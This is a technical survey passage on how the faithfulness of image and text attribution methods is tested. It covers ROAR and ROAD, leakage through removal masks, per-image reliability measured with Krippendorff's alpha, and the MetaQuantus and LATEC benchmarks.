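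### When the missing pixels reveal the class

A retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, but after the evaluator blanks the marked pixels, the blank area still shows which side the object was on. The retrained model can therefore classify perfectly, and the good attribution gets a poor score.

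Their analysis uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. $I(x';C\mid M)$ is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. $I(M;C)$ is the information in the mask's shape, and $I(M;C\mid x')$ is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the filling is a single colour, anyone can identify the mask from the image, so this last term is close to zero and barely offsets the information in the shape.

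Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from smoothed Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on complete images. The ROAR results for the same maps fit this finding, with accuracy at 74.9 percent when 10 percent of the pixels were removed and 75.0 percent when half were removed.

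Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the filled pixels hard to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. It adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages.

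Rong and colleagues found that with this filling they could also skip retraining. They call the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). The table gives rank correlations between the orderings of eight attribution methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each cell gives the value for mean-colour filling, then the value for noisy linear imputation.

| Orderings compared | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
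|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 → 0.61 | −0.26 → 0.26 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 → 0.58 | 0.32 → −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 → 0.84 | 0.12 → 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 → 0.94 | 0.02 → 0.81 |

The evidence for skipping retraining is good on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. The evidence that ROAD is consistent is weaker. On Food-101, whose images are much larger, its two removal orders did not agree at all, and they agreed better when the removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that small differences between the curves can change the ranking. They also say that perfect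 agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be good at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

### Where the rankings differ from deletion and insertion

The appendices to the ROAD paper also allow a direct comparison with tests that leave the model unchanged. In this comparison, deletion and insertion fill missing pixels with the mean colour and measure accuracy instead of the model's output, and ROAD removes the most important pixels first.

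| Pair of tests | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR and deletion | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| ROAR and insertion | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ROAD and deletion | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| ROAD and insertion | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ROAR and ROAD | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Deletion and insertion | 0.01 | 0.32 |

ROAR and deletion both remove the most important pixels first, yet ROAR's ranking is almost unrelated to deletion's and much closer to insertion's. The compactness of the masks may explain this. Scattered holes disrupt a network that was not trained on them, so scattered masks do better on deletion. A retrained network can fill in scattered holes from their surroundings but cannot recover a large missing region, so compact masks do better on ROAR. They should also do better on insertion, because a whole region is easier to recognise than scattered dots.

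Song, Cha and Seo show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) how much the compactness of the removed area can affect accuracy. They removed half of the pixels from the bird photographs in CUB-200, without using the model to choose which ones. Accuracy was 71 percent when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28 percent when they formed one random rectangle.

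Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image. They tested two kinds of blur on three data sets, with nine maps and three removal levels, which gave 162 comparisons each for ROAR and ROAD. Blurring improved the average score in 150 comparisons under ROAR and 154 under ROAD, though many of the gains were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR result on CIFAR-10 to about the level of Grad-CAM.

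Song and colleagues point out that blurring cannot add information about the model, and they prove that a map with no information about the model can score better than a map with some. In their example, the label equals the first of two coin flips. A map that always ranks the first coin highest gets the best possible ROAR score, whatever the model does.

This does not prove that blurring makes a map less faithful. Reversing the sign of every score loses no information either, but it turns a good ranking into a bad one. Blurring may likewise improve a ranking by removing random speckle. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it has no connection to the model. It also casts doubt on the size of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, but their random control removed scattered pixels.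 A random block would have been a harder control to beat.

### Training on random gaps

Another approach is to train a model once on inputs with random parts missing, so that no attribution influences the training and the positions of the gaps are unrelated to the class. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with 50 to 95 percent of its words removed at random.

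Their reason for doing so differs from Hooker and colleagues'. They argue that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt about why the output changed when someone removed a word. Their concern is that the model's response to a marker it never saw in training depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, and people do not expect an explanation to reflect those.

The training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six data sets. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word. It also changed some rankings of explanation methods. On SNLI, a data set for judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues measured how much confidence the model lost when it saw only the selected words. On ordinary models, the Anchors method did better than LIME (a loss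 of 11.9 points against 20.0). On the specially trained models, LIME did better (27.1 against 31.0). Hase and colleagues' own search method did best on both.

Unlike ROAR, this approach can score a single explanation of the model that people use. But the developer must train that model specially before deploying it, so the approach cannot assess explanations of an existing model.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead fine-tune a copy of an existing model on randomly masked inputs. One copy serves for every attribution method. To score an attribution, they take its $s$ top-ranked features out of $d$ and remove a random selection of

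$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

features, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. They repeat this 50 times and record how much accuracy falls. The test never removes more than a tenth of the input, which is also the limit during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, masking a tenth of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 percent, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73.0. The copy is still a different model, and its predictions agree less with the original's when the fine-tuning removes more.

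Zheng and colleagues tested the score on attribution maps whose correct order they could assume. They added increasing amounts of random noise to one map to make five worse versions. A good score should rank the six maps from least to most noise. The table covers tests that remove the most important pixels, and its values run from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the exact reverse. "Sampling only" is R-Fidelity, an earlier score that also removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, but uses the original model and does not cap the removals at a tenth of the input.

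| Images and map | No retraining | ROAR | Sampling only | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity does best, but random sampling alone orders the maps perfectly in three of the five rows. On CIFAR-100 with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, even F-Fidelity's order is only weakly correct. When the tests keep the most important pixels and remove others, all four methods, including the one without retraining, order the maps correctly in every row.

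For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost exactly reverses the expected order, so a map scores better as noise is added. A preference for compact masks cannot be the cause, because noise breaks masks up. Zheng and colleagues blame leakage through the mask and possible problems in training. Leakage could explain ROAR's failure, but not the similar failure of the test without retraining, because a model that never trained on the masks cannot have learned to infer the class from their shapes.

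### Smoothed maps under the new tests

ROAR and ROAD have both compared raw maps with smoothed ones, but Hooker and colleagues and Rong and colleagues report no stability scores. Their results count as partial tests of the trade-off claim if we assume that averaging made the maps more stable, as it usually does. The results for Integrated Gradients are:

| Test | Raw | Smoothed | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
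| Birdsnap, ROAR, top 50% removed (lower is better) | 64.1% | 66.7% | raw |
| Birdsnap, retrained on the top 10% only (higher is better) | 62.6% | 65.4% | smoothed |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR, mean colour | 1st of 4 | 4th of 4 | raw |
| CIFAR-10, retrained, mean colour, least important first | 2nd of 4 | 1st of 4 | smoothed |
| CIFAR-10, retrained, linear filling, either order | 2nd of 4 | 1st of 4 | smoothed |

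The CIFAR-10 rankings also include the squared and variance versions. Only standard ROAR, which removes the most important pixels and fills the gaps with a flat colour, suggests a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed maps' masks alone were nearly enough to identify the class, and the apparent trade-off disappeared when a different filling hid the masks. ROAD, which uses this second filling without retraining, also placed smoothed Integrated Gradients among the best of the eight methods.

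This leaves the question open for other methods and data. Smoothed guided backpropagation did poorly under ROAD. After removal of the half of the pixels it ranked most important, accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 46 percent for smoothed Integrated Gradients. In tests on ImageNet without retraining, Blücher and colleagues found that smoothing roughly halved the combined score of Integrated Gradients.

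Zheng and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the plain gradient on Tiny-ImageNet, but they did not compare a raw map with its smoothed version. Removing Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy more than removing the gradient's (0.229 against 0.202), and keeping them preserved it better (a loss of 0.055 against 0.105). Mehrpanah and colleagues had argued that Grad-CAM is less faithful because it in effect explains a smoother model, and F-Fidelity gives the opposite ranking. But Grad-CAM and the plain gradient differ in much more than smoothness. A direct test of the trade-off would measure the stability of a raw map and its smoothed version, and score both in both removal orders. It would also include a blurred copy of the raw map to separate the effect of averaging over inputs from that of a more compact mask.

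## Testing the scores for reliability, image by image

Nearly all the faithfulness results so far are averages over hundreds or thousands of images. An average can favour the raw map even if the smoothed map scores better on almost half the images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested how consistently the scores rank attribution methods from one image to the next. On their network, the ranking on one image was a poor guide to the ranking on another.

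### Images as raters

Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they check whether different raters who test the same person reach similar results. Tomsett and colleagues applied this idea to attributions. In their analogy, the network is the person, each attribution method is a test, each image is a rater who gives all the tests, and the faithfulness scores are the marks. A reliable score should rank the methods in much the same order on every image.

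Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide for people who classify qualitative data, gives 0.667 as the minimum for drawing conclusions and 0.80 as the threshold for good reliability.

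With many images and no ties, alpha is simply the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. If there are only two methods, it depends on the share $p$ of images on which one of them wins:

$$\alpha = (2p-1)^2$$

A method that wins on 70 percent of images gives an alpha of 0.16, and one that wins on 90 percent gives 0.64, still just below the threshold. A low alpha therefore means that the methods' average ranking is a poor predictor of their ranking on the next image, though one method may still be better on average.

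### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 86 percent accuracy and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer) and DeepSHAP (which approximates Shapley values). They also included an edge detector, which ignores the network.

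They computed three scores, replacing pixels either with the data set's mean colour or with random colours:

- **Most relevant first** is a form of deletion that stops after at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels. It averages the fall in the model's output, so a higher score is better.
- **Least relevant first** does the same from the other end of the ranking, so a lower score is better.
- **Single-pixel correlation** changes one pixel at a time and correlates the falls in output with the attributions. It used 100 randomly chosen pixels.

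The table gives alpha for each score.

| Score | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
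| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest alpha is 0.48, well below 0.65. It drops to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less between images than the ranks of the real methods. So alpha depends on the methods compared as well as on the score.

The low values may partly reflect real differences between images rather than errors in the scores. Human raters all assess the same person, but each image gives the network a different problem, and a method may explain the network better on some images than on others. Alpha cannot separate this variation from errors in the score.

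A low alpha also doesn't make the average ranking unreliable. If single images' rankings correlate at $\alpha$, the average rankings from two separate sets of $n$ images should correlate at about

$$\frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}$$

Even with the lowest alpha in the table, 0.04, two sets of 1,000 images would give average rankings with a correlation of 0.98. Low alpha is therefore a serious problem for anyone deciding which explanation of a particular prediction to trust, but much less serious for a benchmark with many images.

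### Reliable averages that contradict each other

Tomsett and colleagues reported averages with very narrow confidence intervals, but the two removal orders gave opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best and gradient times input scored worst with both replacements.

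Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas removes little information that the network needs. Second, gradient times input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative scores, which mark evidence against the class, and least-relevant-first removal starts with those pixels. Removing them should raise the output, but the network's confidence was already above 99 percent on 59 percent of the images, so the output could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80 percent or less, both methods did better than a random order.

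Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores with each other across images, separately for each method. The single-pixel correlation score was negatively correlated with the least-relevant-first score for all four methods and the edge detector, from −0.09 to −0.22, which they read as a sign that the scores measure different things. But a lower least-relevant-first score is better, and they don't mention reversing its sign. If they did not reverse it, the negative values mean the two scores weakly agree. The two removal orders would then conflict, because their scores are positively correlated, from 0.11 to 0.77. On images where a map scores well by one order, it would tend to score badly by the other.

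Some of that conflict probably reflects the images rather than the maps. If altering a few pixels of an image is enough to make the network's output drop sharply, the drop is large in both removal orders, whatever the attribution. Pictures of frogs fit this explanation. Their maps generally scored better than those of other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant were removed first.

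Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one task. They present their results as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as a general law.

### Tests on larger models

Later studies found low agreement on larger networks too, but the level varied widely between scores. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested 14 attribution methods on eight data sets, with 256 images from each. For ImageNet they used a ResNet18. Most scores had a low alpha. Agreement was highest on the simplest images, which were handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Insertion was among the least consistent scores on almost every data set.

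Gevaert and colleagues also found that versions of the same score with different replacement values correlate fairly well on ImageNet, at 0.54 to 0.92. These correlations measure whether the same images get high scores under both replacement values. They can be high because some images are easy to disrupt, even if the order of the methods changes, so they are compatible with Picard and colleagues' finding that the replacement value affects the ranking of methods.

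*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) tested 12 explanation methods and eight scores on ResNet-50s. On photographs of cars, alpha was 0.61 for a score based on dimming the least relevant parts of the image and 0.07 for one based on dimming the most relevant parts. Training the network on masked images as well, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence, raised the lower alpha to 0.36 but reduced the higher one to 0.50. The average gain in alpha over all scores and data sets was only 0.07.

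A different kind of score can produce high agreement. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, ran two of Tomsett and colleagues' tests on mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class to be explained. Their main score is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two photographs, which can be computed without removing pixels. For a ResNet50, alpha was 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes and 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars. For the smaller network VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

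These values do not show that the mosaic score measures faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score by assigning all its attribution to a single pixel in the right photograph. Such a method would rank first on every image, so the score would look very reliable.

Reliability also depends on the data. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues applied a version of deletion to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). The average rank correlation between samples was 0.845 on a wine dataset with 11 columns, but 0.261 on handwritten digits. Their networks were small, and they too call the experiments illustrations.

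### How large a gap has to be

For a trade-off claim, the relevant comparison is usually between a raw map and its smoothed version on the same images. Let $d$ be the difference between their scores on one image, with an average of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$ over $n$ images. The standard error of the average is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$. By the usual rule of thumb, a gap is distinguishable from noise if it exceeds two standard errors, which requires

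$$s_d < \frac{|\bar d|\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

MeTFA lowered the insertion score of RISE by 0.0048 and that of ScoreCAM by 0.0204, on 1,000 images. The RISE gap passes only if the differences have a standard deviation below 0.076, while the ScoreCAM gap allows up to 0.32. *Is your explanation stable?* does not report these standard deviations, but a plausible example shows what they depend on. Suppose each map's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across images and a correlation of $r$ with the other map's scores. Then

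$$s_d = 0.25\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

| Correlation between the two maps' scores | Standard deviation of the differences | Gap of 0.0048 | Gap of 0.0204 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | within noise | within noise |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | within noise | exceeds noise |
| 0.96 | 0.07 | exceeds noise | exceeds noise |

The middle row uses the highest average correlation that Tomsett and colleagues found between methods. A raw map and its smoothed version may well be more strongly correlated.

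The table also shows why the test should use paired differences. A photograph that the network recognises easily tends to raise both maps' scores, and subtracting one score from the other for each photograph cancels this effect. A test that treats the two sets of scores as independent assumes that the table's first row applies, whatever the actual correlation, and can miss a real trade-off. Readers face the same problem when a paper gives only a separate error bar for each method, because they cannot calculate $s_d$ from the two bars.

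Gevaert and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that uses the ranks of the differences and does not assume they are normally distributed. Using ranks limits the influence of a few images with extreme scores, which small divisors can produce in MeTFA's robust scores. They also recommend reporting the share of images on which each method does better. DeepSHAP had very similar scores overall to DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. Yet DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80 percent of ImageNet images by most scores, and worse on most of the handwritten digits.

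That share can reveal disagreement among images that a precise average hides. If the differences follow a bell curve and the average gap is exactly two standard errors, the map with the better average scores better on only 52.5 percent of 1,000 images. With 10,000 images, the same two-standard-error gap corresponds to 50.8 percent. Either result could support the claim that smoothing reduces the average score, but a user could learn almost nothing from it about whether the smoothed map is worse for a particular prediction.

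*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, using a score that correlates attributions with the effects of removing random groups of pixels. The methods' averages lie between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores of single images have a standard deviation of about 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the score cannot rank methods, but this confuses the spread between images with the uncertainty of an average. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the noise to about 0.007, and the averages on a typical network differ by about four times that much.

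The larger spread could reflect real differences between methods that change from network to network. This would fit another of their tests, in which they found no evidence that any method ranks consistently higher across the eight networks ($p = 0.57$). The spread could also be larger because some averages used fewer images. A separate test measured the share of images on which the top-ranked pixel lies within the object's bounding box, and on three of the networks every result is a multiple of 0.02. A sample of 50 images would produce this pattern, and would also leave noise of about 0.03 in the averages.

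### Why more images cannot remove bias

Noise is error that varies from image to image and shrinks as the number of images grows. Bias is error that pushes the score in the same direction on average, so it remains in the mean however many images the evaluator adds:

$$\bar d = \text{true difference} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \approx \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose smoothing leaves faithfulness unchanged, but the score is 0.0204 too low for spread-out maps. With a standard deviation of 0.32, the standard error is 0.010 for 1,000 images and 0.001 for 100,000. The false trade-off would be about two standard errors in the smaller experiment and twenty in the larger one, so adding images would make it look more convincing without correcting the bias.

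The edge detector's success is a real example. The detector ignores the network and so cannot be faithful to it, yet it was among the best methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first, on 10,000 images and with very narrow confidence intervals. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) similarly added three dummy methods that should have ranked last, and found that no faithfulness score consistently ranked them last. Detecting bias requires a comparison whose correct answer is known in advance, such as between an attribution and a deliberately damaged copy of it.

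*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from Tomsett and colleagues' results that evaluators should use several diverse scores and report where they disagree. This helps only if the scores have different biases. Insertion and ROAR, for example, both seem to give higher scores to maps that mark one compact region. If both rate a smoothed map higher, this shared bias could be the reason.

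## Testing whether the scores detect worse explanations

Hedström and colleagues had no true explanations to check the scores against, so they disturbed the image or the network and compared how each score responded with how they expected a good score to respond.

### MetaQuantus

Under the MetaQuantus framework, a score should hardly change after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class the same, but should change clearly after a disruptive one, which alters the predicted class. For images, the minor disturbance adds noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to every pixel, and the disruptive one adds noise between 0 and 1. A second version of the test multiplies the network's weights by random numbers, which are close to 1 for the minor disturbance and far from 1 for the disruptive one.

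Hedström and colleagues compute four numbers between 0 and 1 and average them:

$$\mathrm{MC} = \tfrac14\big[\,\bar p_{\text{minor}} + (1-\bar p_{\text{disruptive}}) + u_{\text{minor}} + u_{\text{disruptive}}\,\big]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test comparing the scores before and after the disturbance. A high p-value means the scores hardly shifted. The term $u_{\text{minor}}$ is the share of cases in which an attribution method keeps its rank on an image, and $u_{\text{disruptive}}$ is the share in which its score gets worse.

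They tested two faithfulness scores on ImageNet with three attribution methods. The first, Pixel-Flipping, is a form of deletion. The second, Faithfulness Correlation, replaces random groups of pixels with a baseline and correlates the resulting drops in output with the groups' total attributions. The table shows averages over the image and weight versions of the test. Its last column shows the values expected from a score that returns random numbers.

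| Criterion | Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness Correlation | Max-sensitivity | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift after minor disturbance | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Shift after disruption | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Same ranks after minor disturbance | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Worse score after disruption | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.698 | 0.480 | 0.610 | 0.46 |

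Faithfulness Correlation ranks explanation methods about as consistently as random numbers would. After noise too faint to see was added to the image, a method kept its rank in 34 percent of cases, and with three methods chance alone would give 33 percent. The cause may be that the score chooses pixel groups at random. If so, recomputing it on an unchanged image would change the ranks just as much. Pixel-Flipping is clearly more consistent. Max-sensitivity, the stability measure, keeps its ranks more reliably than either faithfulness score, so when someone repeats an experiment behind a trade-off claim, the faithfulness results are more likely to change than the stability results.

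The first row barely distinguishes between scores. If a disturbance only scatters the scores without shifting them, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A good score therefore tends to get about 0.5 on this criterion, which limits its overall average to about 0.88.

Requiring a score to change when the network is disrupted has a deeper problem. The attribution is recomputed on the disrupted network, so it may describe that network accurately. In the lender's model, for example, someone could replace the weights 4, 1, 2 and 3 with any other numbers, and the new gradient would still predict every change exactly. Infidelity would correctly be 0 before and after, but MetaQuantus would give infidelity a worse rating because it did not change. To test whether a score detects a worse explanation, an evaluator has to damage the explanation and leave the model alone, as Zheng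 and colleagues did when they added noise to finished maps.

### LATEC

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares far more scores. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 attribution methods and 20 scores, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure how simple a map is. It uses nine data sets of three kinds: images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as points in space. With three networks for each kind of data, this makes 7,560 combinations. Each combination is scored on 50 inputs, which gives 378,000 scores in all.

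To measure disagreement, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks under different scores varied significantly less than random ranks would. They did in only about 27 percent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT on images, but in a large majority for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which all approximate Shapley values. Both proportions cover faithfulness, stability and simplicity scores together. The scores agree partly because some methods rank near the top or bottom. Kernel SHAP is near the bottom by most faithfulness scores, so its ranks cannot vary widely.

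Some scores favour methods that work in the same way as the score. Occlusion blanks whole squares of an image. It ranks third of 17 methods by region perturbation, which also removes squares, but 15th by deletion, which removes small groups of pixels. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that the pixel-removal scores create, and it is negatively correlated with those scores.

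Klein and colleagues also publish each method's average rank for faithfulness and for stability. These ranks allow a direct check of the trade-off across methods. In the table below, a positive rank correlation means that more stable methods tend to be more faithful, and a negative one suggests a trade-off.

| Data | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 3D volumes | 0.48 | 0.49 |
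| Point clouds | −0.27 | −0.72 |

The image results show no sign of a trade-off. Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over several baselines, ranks first for faithfulness and joint first for stability on both kinds of network. The results for point clouds on transformers show a strong apparent trade-off. Three methods based on attention weights are the most stable there but among the least faithful, while LIME is the least stable but ranks second for faithfulness. The correlation between stability and faithfulness is still −0.59 when the attention methods are excluded.

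The faithfulness scores disagree with each other, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how the ranks of the 14 methods tested on point clouds correlate between max-sensitivity and individual faithfulness scores.

| Faithfulness score | Correlation with stability |
|---|---|
| Insertion | −0.68 |
| Deletion | −0.35 |
| ROAD | 0.42 |
| Infidelity | 0.50 |

Insertion shows a trade-off and infidelity suggests the opposite, although the methods, networks and data are the same. With 14 methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.54 in size to be distinguishable from zero, and only the insertion correlation does. Even so, the scores can disagree sharply about a single method. Raw attention, which ranks third for stability, ranks first by infidelity and last by deletion. Its infidelity rank should be treated with some caution because infidelity depends on both the size and sign of the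 values in a map, and Klein and colleagues rescaled every map and kept only positive values.

These comparisons are all between different methods. An appendix tests the trade-off claim more directly by smoothing five of the best methods on images. The average faithfulness score changed by less than 0.01 for four of them and fell from 0.422 to 0.345 for DeepLIFT, mainly because of the infidelity metric. Klein and colleagues conclude that smoothing doesn't substantially improve faithfulness or stability. But the stability part of this test may have been unable to detect a gain. The normalised max-sensitivity of gradient times input is 1.000 with and without smoothing, possibly because it had reached the end of its scale. In a separate test, Klein and colleagues found that noise similar to SmoothGrad's did make Expected Gradients more stable, and they report no loss of faithfulness.

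### Models with a known answer

An evaluator who writes a model by hand knows exactly which features it uses. Suppose such a model receives four features, each present or absent, and ignores the last two. One version outputs 1 only if both of the first two features are present, and the other outputs 1 if at least one of them is. All four features are present in the input and absent in the baseline.

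A correct attribution is (1, 1, 0, 0). A damaged one, (1, 0, 1, 0), replaces a feature the model uses with one it doesn't use. The table gives the scores for both. Ties go to the feature listed first, and the infidelity perturbation removes one random feature.

| Model needs | Attribution | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
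| Both features | correct | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Both features | damaged | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Either feature | correct | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Either feature | damaged | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

When the model needs both features, removing the first brings the output to 0, so deletion can't detect an error in second place. When either feature is enough, restoring the first brings the output to 1, so insertion can't detect the damage. Infidelity also misses it in this case, because removing a single feature doesn't change the output. Insertion minus deletion detects the damage in both versions, with 0.5 for the correct attribution and 0.25 for the damaged one. This is a reason to report both insertion and deletion, whether or not their biases cancel.

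Here the correct answer was easy to state because two features had no effect. If every feature has some effect, even complete knowledge of the model may not determine which features are most important. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Researchers often use the last two for text, and both depend only on which features rank highest, here the top two. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only those features remain, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed, and higher is better.

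Their proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The other values that matter are the outputs for four pairs of features:

| Features present | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Three attributions then each win by one score:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
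|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution lists the exact effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features, 1 and 2, produce an output of only 1 without the others, so it has the worst sufficiency. Features 2 and 3 preserve the most output by themselves. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output most, because only features 1 and 2 remain. Any two of the three scores rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders.

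The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output, and dividing everything by 20 turns the output into a probability without changing any ranking. The proof doesn't involve random sampling or a trained network, so more data or a better estimate could not remove the disagreement.

### Measurement error or different requirements

One view is that the conflicting scores all measure the same thing imperfectly, so researchers should look for the most reliable score or combine many. MetaQuantus searches for reliable scores, while Klein and colleagues average the ranks from all the scores of a given kind and report how much those ranks vary. Tomsett and colleagues, who test for agreement between images, also treat low reliability as a defect.

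Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the conflict arises because the scores test different claims about the model. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but an attribution is a list of numbers that can be read in several ways. It could be a forecast of what happens when features change, a claim that the output depends on the top features, or a claim that those features are enough to support the output.

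They support this by rewriting eight existing scores in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and the deletion-like score of Samek and colleagues, for example, both reward a fall in the output and differ only in which features the evaluator removes. The common form leaves out retraining tests, which change the model itself.

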